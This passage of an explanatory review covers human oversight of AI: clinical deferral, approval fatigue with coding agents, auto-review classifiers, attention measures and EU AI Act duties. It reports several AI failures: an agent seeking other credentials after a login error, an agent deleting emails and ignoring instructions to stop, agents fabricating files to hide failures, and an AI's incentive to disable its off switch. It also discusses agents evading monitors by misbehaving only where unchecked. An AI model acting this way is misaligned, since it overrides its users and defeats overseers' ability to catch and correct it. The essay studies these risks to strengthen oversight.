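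Mou and colleagues also warn that employers could use records of an expert's accuracy to monitor them, and they want experts to be able to override the system. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues have tested their systems with working clinicians.

### Deferral in real clinics

Recent trials with clinicians, which tested deferral without estimating fatigue, raise another problem, that deferring may itself make the expert worse. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues, in which clinicians who were told that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians with no model. FALCON's simulation excludes this effect because the simulated expert's accuracy depends only on the number of cases. It also treats every case as equally tiring, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, although a good deferral rule will tend to send people the hardest ones.

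Deferral rules can also miss cases that should go to a person. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* describes a randomised trial with 2,164 outpatients in which a chatbot answered questions and called in a nurse when it detected uncertainty. The chatbot failed to flag six of the 40 replies that reviewers later judged uncertain or potentially harmful.

The largest success is a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women. According to ecancer's *AI supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, the AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas for them. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) reports that women in the AI group had 12% fewer cancers that surfaced between screenings.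 The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no worse than the usual two readers, and it did. The AI assigned the mammograms based on the images and had no information about how tired the radiologists were.

### Why the lower limit matters

Zhang and colleagues use their limits mainly to control costs, so that a hospital can choose how much expert time to spend. The upper limit keeps spending within budget. The lower limit also stops the system from phasing the human out, though they say little about this use.

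A system scored only on correct answers gains nothing by sending cases to a person whose answers are slightly worse than its own. Suppose the AI in the earlier example improves from 70% to 96% on every case. The expert's best is 95%, so without a lower limit the expert's share drops from 52 cases to none. The score doesn't measure the effect on the expert, who loses practice as Bainbridge's plant operators did, or on the hospital, which no longer has fresh human answers to compare with the AI's. If a new scanner then cuts the AI's real accuracy to 80%, the system may keep assigning cases as though it were still 96%.

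Keeping the expert involved sacrifices relatively few correct answers. With the 96% AI, reserving 20 of every 100 cases for the expert loses less than one correct answer. With the 70% AI, raising the expert's share from 52 cases to 60 loses about a third of one. Raising it to 80 loses about three, because the expert is then tired. Any minimum share should therefore leave the expert room for rest.

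A quota guarantees that cases reach a person, but not that the person reads them carefully or that they are the cases where a second opinion would help. In the Swedish trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram, a much stricter minimum than anything in FALCON. The trial still cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

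## AI agents that limit how often they ask for approval

An AI agent that writes software or manages email can delete files, spend money or publish private data in seconds. Many agents therefore have an approval gate. Before certain actions, the agent escalates, which means it pauses, shows a person what it is about to do and waits for a yes or no. Because the agent has already chosen what to do, the person can approve or reject the action with one click, whereas the expert in FALCON had to work out an answer to each case.

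After many routine requests, people start approving them without reading, which developers call approval fatigue. Some companies now let their agents ask far less often. This may save people's attention for the requests that matter, but it also means that software decides which actions people see.

### How people answer requests

Users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve those too. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they look at plans more closely. But people also reject plans because they prefer another approach, which is seldom a reason to refuse a routine command.

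By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that lets some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allow any code in a particular programming language, which lets the agent do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

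In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices did so more often than the rest, perhaps because they used agents more heavily.

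Experience also changes how people supervise. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's finding that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that experienced users give the agent more freedom. Experienced users also interrupt the agent somewhat more often, so some of them may have switched from checking each step to watching the work and stepping in.

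Approval requests are often hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the request gave too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script shows the script's name but not the code inside it. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when short of time. A system that learned from their past approvals could wrongly treat hurried approvals as evidence that they trusted the agent.

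The most direct evidence of fatigue comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and included one clearly dangerous command among the approval requests in each session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. This looks like fatigue, although testers who had answered 50 requests may have been quick clickers from the start. Fatigue can't be the whole problem, because about five in six testers missed the command even early on. Testers had nothing of their own at risk, so people guarding their own files may do better.

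### Letting another model answer

Anthropic's response is auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review later.
2. A classifier checks the other actions. Its first pass is a quick yes or no that leans towards blocking.
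3. If the first pass blocks an action, the classifier looks again and reasons through the case before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the agent stops and a person has to decide.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. The second pass cuts the share of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but raises the share of real unwanted actions that get through from 6.6% to 17%. The 17% comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but took something the user said as permission. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up some proposed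 changes hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

In the experiment with testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, far better than 13.6%, though clearly dangerous commands are easy for a classifier to catch. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the users. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

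OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar option called Auto-review. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted area where it can edit files and run commands, and asks for approval before doing anything outside it. With Auto-review, a separate agent answers those requests. According to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*, this agent can approve even a high-risk action if the user has authorised it clearly enough.

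Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, give a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, of which 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewing agent approved 713 of them and refused seven. After these refusals, Codex found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. In tests with synthetic cases, the reviewing agent caught about 90% of actions that went too far. Trębacz and colleagues warn that it isn't designed to stop a model that hides its intentions. Such a model might make a request look harmless or misbehave inside the sandbox.

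Neither system estimates how attentive a particular user is. Both replace the user's review with the model's, however careful the user is. For a careful reviewer, this has the same effect as being wrongly judged unready, and Anthropic concedes that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action properly. That person can correct the error by switching auto mode off.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

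If approval requests wear people out, there may be a best number to send. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, looked for that number using 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them deliberately hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block.

Other reviewers might have labelled the actions differently. Turan had an AI model judge the same actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict follower of rules. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 actions safe and the cautious one 45. No people took part, so the result illustrates how much the labels depend on attitudes to risk but doesn't measure how much human reviewers disagree.

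A guard, which is software that decides which actions go to a person, then gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and escalated those above a threshold. Turan first assumed a perfect reviewer and counted the worst misses as 50 times as costly as a false alarm. The cheapest policy was then to escalate almost everything. Next, Turan simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain capacity and then declines:

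reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but never below 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 makes no mistakes in the first 25 reviews, catches 60% of dangerous actions after 45, and catches 20% after 65. If the guard escalates all 125 actions, about half of them reach the reviewer when the catch rate is at or near 20%.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
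|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This result depends on reviewer fatigue, which Turan acknowledges assuming rather than measuring in people. If each review makes later ones less reliable, continuing to send the reviewer harmless actions will eventually do more harm than good. When this happens depends on the invented numbers and the mix of actions. Two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, so the best shares in the table are no guide to everyday work, where a guard may refuse only a handful of actions in 10,000. Turan also warns that an attacker could deliberately overload a reviewer to get a harmful action approved.

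Like the simulated reviewer, Anthropic's testers got worse over a session, but they started by catching about 17% of dangerous actions instead of 100%. If a fresh reviewer catches only 17%, changing how often the agent asks for approval cannot raise that share. Making requests understandable may then help more than making fewer of them.

### Several agents and one person

Agents also interrupt people to ask for facts they lack, such as the latest delivery date that a purchasing manager would accept. The agent can ask the manager, search old orders, or get on with work that doesn't depend on the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice for several agents that share one person. In each period, the person is free with some probability and can answer at most one question. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry penalties, and the aim is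 to minimize the total.

Suppose an agent has asked its question and has nothing to do until it gets the answer. While the person is busy, another search is worthwhile if:

chance of success × (cost of an answer + cost of the expected wait) > cost of the search

The paper's example assigns a penalty of 1 to getting an answer from the person and 1 to each period of waiting. The person is free half of the time, so the expected wait is two periods and a successful search avoids a total penalty of 3. If each search has a penalty of 0.1, it is worthwhile when its chance of success is above about 3.3%. There is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and if they do, each search has a 50% chance of finding it. Each failure makes it less likely that the answer is there, so the chance of success falls from 30% to 21%, 14%, 8%, 4% and then 2%. The agent should stop searching after five failures,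 when the chance is below the 3.3% threshold.

When the agent should first ask depends on the penalty for interrupting the person. The agent should ask at once if the penalty is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if the penalty is 3, and after three failed searches if the penalty is 8.

In the model, an agent with other work to do often has more reason to ask early, because it can do that work, such as comparing prices, while it waits for an answer. An agent with nothing else to do would waste that time, so it does better to search first. In at least 88% of the settings that Wang, Liu and Wang examined, giving an agent one more unit of work raised the number of questions the person could expect to answer.

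Letting agents withdraw a question once they find the answer can also increase the demands on the person. In one example, an agent that can't search after asking will search first and ask only if the search fails, which happens half the time. An agent that can keep searching and withdraw its question asks at once. The person then receives a question every time instead of half the time, and answers it 75% of the time instead of 50%. The total penalty falls only from 3.60 to 3.55, assuming a penalty of 1 for each interruption. If that were above 1.1, the agent would do better to search first.

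The best order for answering agents' questions depends on all the questions waiting. Suppose question A is urgent but its answer is probably in the records, while question B is less urgent but its answer probably isn't there. If only these two are waiting, the person should answer A first. If question C is also waiting and only the person can answer it, they should start with B. Meanwhile, the agent with question A can search the records and will probably find the answer, leaving the person free for C. An agent with information about only its own task can't work out this order, so something has to coordinate the queue.

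Wang, Liu and Wang designed a method for limiting how often AI agents ask for approval. In 864 simulated cases, its costs were on average 0.07% above the lowest possible and 18% below those of a policy that always asked. They also tested it with real language models that handled purchases while a script played the person. When the person was rarely free and searching was expensive, its costs were 11% lower than those of a policy that ignored the competition between agents, but the test used only ten sets of tasks and the savings varied widely.

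In this model, the person never tires or makes a mistake, so their tenth answer is as good as their first, and every successful search is correct. The assumption about searches would be dangerous for an agent looking for permission, since Anthropic's classifier often went wrong by mistaking something in the conversation for consent.

### Calling in a worker at Alibaba

In August 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba tested a form of escalation with real customers on its shopping site Taobao. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which covered 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that handled standard enquiries and to handle all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent. Only about 6% of chats were standard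 enough for the agent.

An algorithm monitored the agent's chats and called in the worker if the customer seemed frustrated or the problem was too hard for the agent. Workers could also watch the chats and step in on their own. The researchers compared each group of chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start. The table gives their estimates of chat length as ordinary percentages, converted from a logarithmic scale.

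| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back with the same problem | Average rating out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm called the worker because the problem was too hard | 44% | 21% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm called the worker because the customer was frustrated | 9% | 50% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
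| Worker stepped in unasked | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points, but not significant at the 5% level | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | 48% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Customer service chats went better when workers stepped in on their own than when the algorithm called them in to help a frustrated customer. But ratings held up best when the algorithm called them in for a hard problem. Wang, Zhu and colleagues conclude that timing matters more than who starts the handover. Workers who stepped in unasked usually did so early, and the algorithm also usually called them early when a problem was too hard. But it tended to detect frustration late, and workers then sent about nine messages instead of ten and made less effort to find a solution.

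This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it. Alibaba randomised which workers had an AI agent, but not who started each handover. An alarm that sounds only when customers are already annoyed will precede bad ratings even if the worker does everything right, and matching chats by customer, worker and topic probably can't correct for this. Pay may also have mattered, because workers earned a quality bonus on the chats they handled alone, while their pay for the agent's chats seems to have depended only on how many there were.

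Customers rated the chats in which nobody stepped in almost as badly as the ones with frustrated customers, though they came back no more often. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the low ratings to the agent's style of communication. A supervisor who looked only at escalated chats would have missed the problem.

### Who decides what people see

The argument for fewer requests is that attention is scarce, and the Alibaba experiment gives it some support. Workers with an AI agent switched away less often from the chats they handled themselves, and customers rated those chats slightly higher, by 0.09 points. But people can't object to an action they never see. In OpenAI's snapshot, the user gets three requests and can't tell from them whether the 713 approvals were sound. Someone who reviews so little also loses practice and knows less about the agent's work when a request does arrive.

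People don't necessarily answer approval requests more carefully when they get fewer of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day, which took about 11 minutes on average. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model referred ten actions to the user for approval, including all seven excessive ones. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money.

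The first group blocked 60% of the excessive actions, the second 54% and the third 40%. People in the third group chose "ask" for 81% of their rules. They averaged about 11 requests instead of 18, yet approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40% in the first group. Part of the gap may be because people who chose "never" didn't get those requests. Yan also recruited some of the third group later, without random assignment. Eighteen requests are probably too few to tire anyone, so the study doesn't test whether asking less prevents fatigue over weeks of work.

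The dispute is partly about what should determine how often an agent asks for approval. Fixed rules are the easiest to inspect, because anyone can check beforehand what they will do. In *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a system for running scientific computing jobs, the agent may edit files in the user's project without asking. It must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home folder, where it might otherwise change its own permissions, and before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. But fixed rules ignore context, so the agent has to ask before submitting a harmless job but can make a disastrous edit inside the project without asking. If the agent asks too often, users write the sweeping exceptions that Anthropic found.

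A separate guard model can consider the context and doesn't get tired. Trębacz and colleagues also argue for keeping it separate because the main agent's training to complete tasks pushes it to treat an approval request as an obstacle. When one company builds both models, though, the separation is incomplete because they may share the same mistakes. *Let the Agent Do It?* also points out that agents are designed to look for another route, so a refusal may not stop them.

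An agent may have the best information about its own uncertainty, and the model of agents competing for one person's attention depends on that information. But an agent can also wrongly decide that it doesn't need to ask. Anthropic describes an agent that hit a login error and searched for other credentials instead of asking. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting, but it started deleting her emails and continued when she told it to stop. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, expects agents to do some of the reasoning about when to escalate, but recommends enforcing important limits outside the agent, in a small mechanism that people can verify.

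These approaches can work together if the agent and the guard can add approval requests but can't remove those required by a fixed rule. A person has to choose how much the guard may approve alone, and the choice can depend on how busy people are. Wang, Liu and Wang mention that the restaurant-booking company OpenTable can adjust the escalation thresholds of its customer service agents when staff are short. That keeps the queue short, but agents may then act alone on cases that a person would otherwise have seen.

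Overseers could check the guard by reviewing a random sample of the actions it approved. If 1% of its approvals were wrong, a sample of 50 would have about a 39% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 300 about a 95% chance. Overseers could review 300 actions in a month by reading ten a day, which is few enough to read properly.

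## Measuring whether the people who oversee AI agents are paying attention

A company can sample its guard model's approvals to find out how often the guard is wrong, but it also needs to know how carefully its staff answer the requests that still reach them. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) propose several ways to measure this. They argue that supervising AI systems weakens the attention, judgement and skill that supervision requires. Their paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiments.

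### What each measure would show

The simplest measure is the time a person spends on each request. Mitchell and colleagues would worry if review times fell while the approval rate stayed the same, or if people spent no longer on complicated requests than on simple ones. Very short times are good evidence of inattention. Someone who approves a 500-word plan after five seconds hasn't read it, since that takes two minutes at about 250 words a minute. Long times are weaker evidence of attention, because the person may have been doing something else. A gradual fall in review times is also ambiguous, since people get faster as they learn what to look for.

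Another possible warning sign is a fall in how often people disagree with the agent. But they will also disagree less if the agent gets better. Suppose an overseer reviews 1,000 requests and never rejects a good one:

| | Bad requests | Share the overseer catches | Rejections | Bad requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 80% | 40 | 10 |
| The agent improves | 25 | 80% | 20 | 5 |
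| The overseer tires | 50 | 40% | 20 | 30 |

The rejection rate halves in both cases, but the tired overseer approves six times as many bad requests as the one with the better agent.

Mitchell and colleagues also suggest tracking whether people ask for more information when the stakes rise. Someone who opens a setup script before letting the agent run it has at least tried to find out what it does. But an expert may already know what the script does, and people don't need to ask for more if the agent's request contains all the relevant facts.

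Planted errors measure attention more directly. The system occasionally shows the overseer a request that its designers know to be bad, records whether the overseer approves it, and blocks the action either way. Airport security similarly uses software that adds fake threats to X-ray images of bags. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command was also a test of this kind.

Missing a single planted error is weak evidence that an overseer is inattentive. Suppose one overseer in ten is inattentive at any given moment, and that inattentive people miss 80% of planted errors while attentive people miss 20%. After a miss, the chance that the person is inattentive rises from 10% to about 31%. That is high enough to justify suggesting a break, one of the responses Mitchell and colleagues have in mind, but not a reprimand.

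Ten planted errors give a better but still rough estimate. Someone who catches 80% in the long run will catch six or fewer out of ten about 12% of the time. At one planted error per hundred requests, collecting ten results takes a thousand requests. Planted errors are therefore better for measuring how a person or team does over several weeks than for deciding whether someone is ready now.

When an overseer misses a planted error, the test doesn't show why. The cause matters because a tired overseer needs rest, while one who has lost the skill needs practice. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that suggests endoscopists who had worked with AI lost skill. If the planted errors are cruder than real ones, overseers may learn to spot them but still miss the real ones. Employers should tell overseers that some requests are fake, because a secret test would be hard to distinguish from manipulation.

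The most unusual proposal, from Mitchell and colleagues, is to check whether the agent's writing becomes more confident, easier to skim, or longer and denser as the user shows more signs of fatigue. Such a change could mean that the agent is adapting to people who no longer check its work. It could also be harmless, since a tired reader may benefit from a shorter message, and an agent normally writes its final summary at the end of a long session.

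Researchers could separate these explanations by giving an agent the same task with two conversation histories, one from an alert user and one from a tired user. They could then test whether people miss more errors in the plan it writes for the tired user.

### How tired approvals could train an agent

Mitchell and colleagues want to track the agent's style because they fear a feedback loop:

1. People who supervise an agent for a long time get tired or lose track of what it is doing.
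2. They approve its plans quickly, and accept explanations that read well without checking them.
3. The developer counts each approval as a success and uses it to train the agent.
4. Training makes the features of approved plans more common, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and oversimplified steps.
5. These features make plans easier to skim, so people check them even less, and their next approvals are a worse guide to quality.

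This could happen without any developer wanting careless oversight. An invented example also suggests that most reviewers could be alert. Suppose an agent can write a thorough plan that lists the risks or a smooth one that leaves them out. Alert overseers approve 90% of thorough plans and 80% of smooth ones. Tired overseers find the list of risks tedious and often send it back, so they approve 70% of thorough plans and 95% of smooth ones. If tired people do a share t of the reviews, the approval rates are:

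thorough plans: 90 − 20t percent

smooth plans: 80 + 15t percent

Smooth plans get more approvals once t exceeds 10/35, or about 29%. Above that point, training on approvals favours leaving out the risks, even though most reviewers are alert and prefer to see them.

Evidence is mixed on whether tired people check less carefully. Anthropic's testers did worse late in a session, but the mammogram readers in England showed no clear decline. *Human–AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (Al-Refai, Colunga Reyes and colleagues, 2025) describes research in which radiologists covered images less systematically as they tired. Tired people may therefore search less systematically before their results get worse.

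There is better evidence that people accept output because it reads well. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users treated fluent writing or citations as signs of accuracy. In another study, experienced developers assumed that an agent would reliably follow its plan. These findings are about users in general, so they don't show that fatigue makes the problem worse.

The step from approval to training is the least certain. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings, and companies often evaluate agents by how many tasks they complete and how often users disapprove. But evaluating an agent by its approvals is different from training it on them, and Mitchell and colleagues name no company that trains agents on the approvals of tired users. They also argue that the shift towards AI raters makes human feedback a less dependable corrective. But that shift could weaken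 this loop, because an AI rater doesn't get tired.

Research on flattery supports the idea that training on ratings can reward the wrong things. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which flattering models endorsed users more often than other people did, and users preferred and trusted those models more. In another study, people favourably rated conversations with Claude that left their beliefs or actions less in line with reality.

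Nobody has shown the whole loop in operation, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". Researchers could test it directly by training one copy of an agent on approvals from rested reviewers and another on approvals from the same people after hours of work, then having fresh reviewers look for errors in both copies' plans. In the meantime, developers who train on approvals could discard those from sessions in which the reviewer missed a planted error. Mitchell and colleagues similarly want developers to check approvals against independent measures of oversight.

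### When an agent can predict what nobody will check

If an overseer inspects a random 30% of an agent's actions and recognises every bad one they inspect, they have a 30% chance of finding any given bad action and about a 97% chance of finding at least one of ten bad actions. If the agent can predict which actions they will skip, and misbehaves only in those, they will find none, even though they inspect just as many. Errors planted at random wouldn't reveal the problem, because the overseer would still catch 30% of them.

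An agent could develop this pattern without intending to deceive. If training penalises only the errors that people catch, it will tend to remove those and leave the rest. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for instance by fabricating files or substituting sources when they couldn't get the ones they needed. This research is evidence that agents conceal failures, but not that they time the concealment to match a person's lapses.

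A live measure of the overseer's attention would make such timing easier. Companies can make it harder by waiting until the agent has acted before randomly choosing what to inspect, and by hiding both the choice and the attention data from the agent.

### Who should hold the readings

An agent could use readings of its overseer's attention to choose a better time to ask a question or to send less information at once. Mitchell and colleagues mention adapting to the user this way to reduce overload. But the same readings would also show the agent when its overseer is most likely to miss an error. A separate program could keep the readings and tell the agent only whether to ask now or wait. An agent repeatedly told to wait might still infer that the overseer is struggling, but it would learn much less than from a continuous score.

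The separate program could also alert the overseer, like the "guardian agents" that Mitchell and colleagues describe. If it only suggests a break, wrongly judging the overseer unready is a minor annoyance. But if it can send the overseer's requests elsewhere, the overseer needs to be able to see and challenge its verdict.

Unlike an overseer, an employer can hire more reviewers or reduce the number of requests. It can also use the readings against its staff. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data in performance reviews.

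They also cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to aim for it. If a bonus depends on review time, people can wait thirty seconds before they click "approve". If it depends on disagreement, they can reject a harmless request now and then. If it depends on asking for evidence, they can open files without reading them. Planted errors are harder to catch without doing the work, although colleagues may warn each other about them. People who expect punishment for being tired will also try to hide it, which makes it harder to give them rest.

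Showing the readings only to the overseer avoids most of these problems. But tired people can be poor judges of their own performance, as Saxby and colleagues found with drivers. Someone with a long queue and a daily target may also be unable to stop, even if they accept that they need to.

A reasonable arrangement would show overseers their own readings immediately but withhold them from the agent. A separate monitor could suggest a break or call in a second reviewer. The employer would get averages for each team or shift, which are enough to show whether people miss more planted errors after the third hour. Averages offer little privacy in a team of two, so very small teams would need to be combined. The case for giving employers individual results is stronger where a lapse could kill someone, but employers should agree with staff beforehand on who may see the results and for what purpose.

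Some remedies don't require measuring attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from approving the output. A compulsory break helps people who haven't noticed that they are tired, but it also interrupts people who are still fresh.

### Estimating workload from a submarine's data

A system can also avoid monitoring the person by estimating their workload from their surroundings. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) presents a design for such a system, intended for a sailor who watches for cyberattacks on a submarine's network of nearly a thousand devices, alongside other duties. An AI system flags suspicious events and explains its reasoning for the sailor to review. The paper cites a survey in which security teams received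 an average of 4,484 alerts a day, couldn't act on 67% of them and reported that 83% were false alarms.

The design treats workload as high when, for example, the submarine is at periscope depth, is tracking more than 15 contacts or has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour. The system then shows the sailor fewer low-value alerts. It separately estimates the risk of attack based on whether outside connections are active, and lowers the threshold for showing an alert when that risk is high.

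The paper has no data on how well the method works. Conklin and colleagues say the rules need calibration. Their central claim is that the data the method uses can predict how well people review alerts, and they call this a hypothesis. The method also can't distinguish a sailor who slept well from one on the same submarine who didn't.

Conklin and colleagues warn that an attacker might influence the volume of alerts, but elsewhere in the paper they list alert volume as one of the system's inputs. If the system treated a flood of false alerts as high workload, it could start hiding more alerts during an attack.

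The design has two safeguards that would suit any system that decides what an overseer sees. It records everything the AI handled alone, so that someone can check later whether hiding it was right. It also regularly makes the operator review some items they would not otherwise see, which helps the operator stay in practice.

### What EU law requires of human oversight

Article 14 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person in charge of oversight must be able to:

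- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, which the Act calls automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system so that it stops safely.

Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them in that work.

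These duties concern what the person is able to do, and neither article explicitly requires anyone to measure whether the person actually does it. A company could comply on paper by providing a clear interface, a stop button and trained staff, even if those staff approve everything. A regulator might argue that such oversight isn't effective, and results from tests with planted errors would be useful evidence.

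Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An agent that writes software usually isn't one of them. The article also doesn't apply directly to cars or aircraft, which have their own safety laws.

### The ban on inferring emotions at work

An employer who monitors overseers also has to comply with Article 5, which bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The law firm Freshfields cites the imbalance of power in those settings as a reason for the ban. The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, including facial expressions, voices and the way a person types.

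The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) treat fatigue and pain as physical states, not emotions. A system that detects tiredness in pilots to prevent accidents therefore falls outside the ban, and so does one that infers emotions only from written text, according to the law firm CMS. The guidelines are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

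The Commission reads the medical and safety exception narrowly. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025), it doesn't cover systems that detect burnout or depression at work. The guidelines also limit "safety" to protecting life and health, so the exception could apply to the operator of a nuclear plant but probably not to a company worried about deleted files.

Review times, rejection rates and planted errors don't involve inferring emotions from biometric data, so the ban shouldn't affect them. A camera that only detects drowsiness should also be lawful under this article, although data protection law still applies. A system that infers frustration from someone's typing would probably break the ban.

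Under the guidelines, a school may not use emotion recognition to infer students' interest and attention, but it may use software that only tracks where their eyes point during an online exam. By analogy, an employer would be legally safer recording whether overseers look at a request than estimating how engaged they are. An engagement index like NASA's could therefore be legally risky in an office.

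The Act also classes AI systems as high-risk if they monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour, or allocate tasks based on individual behaviour. A monitor that judged overseers' attention and sent their requests to colleagues could do both. It would then need human oversight of its own under Article 14, and the employer would have to inform workers before using it. A timer with a fixed limit probably wouldn't count as an AI system.

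### When the rules apply

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems but didn't change the wording of the emotion ban or of Articles 14 and 26.

| Provision | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Articles 14 and 26 for listed uses, such as employment and credit assessment | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
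| Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market before the current dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

The 2026 regulation also softened a general duty to make sure that staff understand AI well enough. Companies must now take measures to support that understanding, but don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

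EU law therefore already restricts how employers may monitor overseers, but the duty to make oversight effective doesn't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. The technical standards that would help companies meet that duty are also late. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), standards bodies had published only one by then, on quality management.

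## A formal model of when an AI should trust the person at the switch

EU law will require that people can stop a high-risk AI system safely. But a system that plans its own actions may have a reason to prevent that, because it can achieve almost any goal more easily if it keeps running. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small mathematical model to work out when a robot would do better to leave its off switch enabled. The answer depends partly on how well the robot expects the person to use the switch, so the model includes an estimate of the person's readiness.

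### Why uncertainty favours the off switch

The robot has one action in mind and three options:

- Act at once. The robot bypasses the person, for example by disabling its off switch.
- Switch itself off.
- Defer. The robot proposes the action and waits, and the person either allows it or switches the robot off.

The action has some value to the person, which may be negative, and switching off has a value of 0. The robot's only aim is to get the best result for the person. The person knows the action's value but can't fully explain it, so the robot can only estimate it.

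Suppose the robot estimates an 80% chance that the action has a value of 1 and a 20% chance that it has a value of −1. Acting at once is worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Deferring to a perfectly rational person is worth 0.8 on average, because they would allow the action if it was good and stop it if it was harmful.

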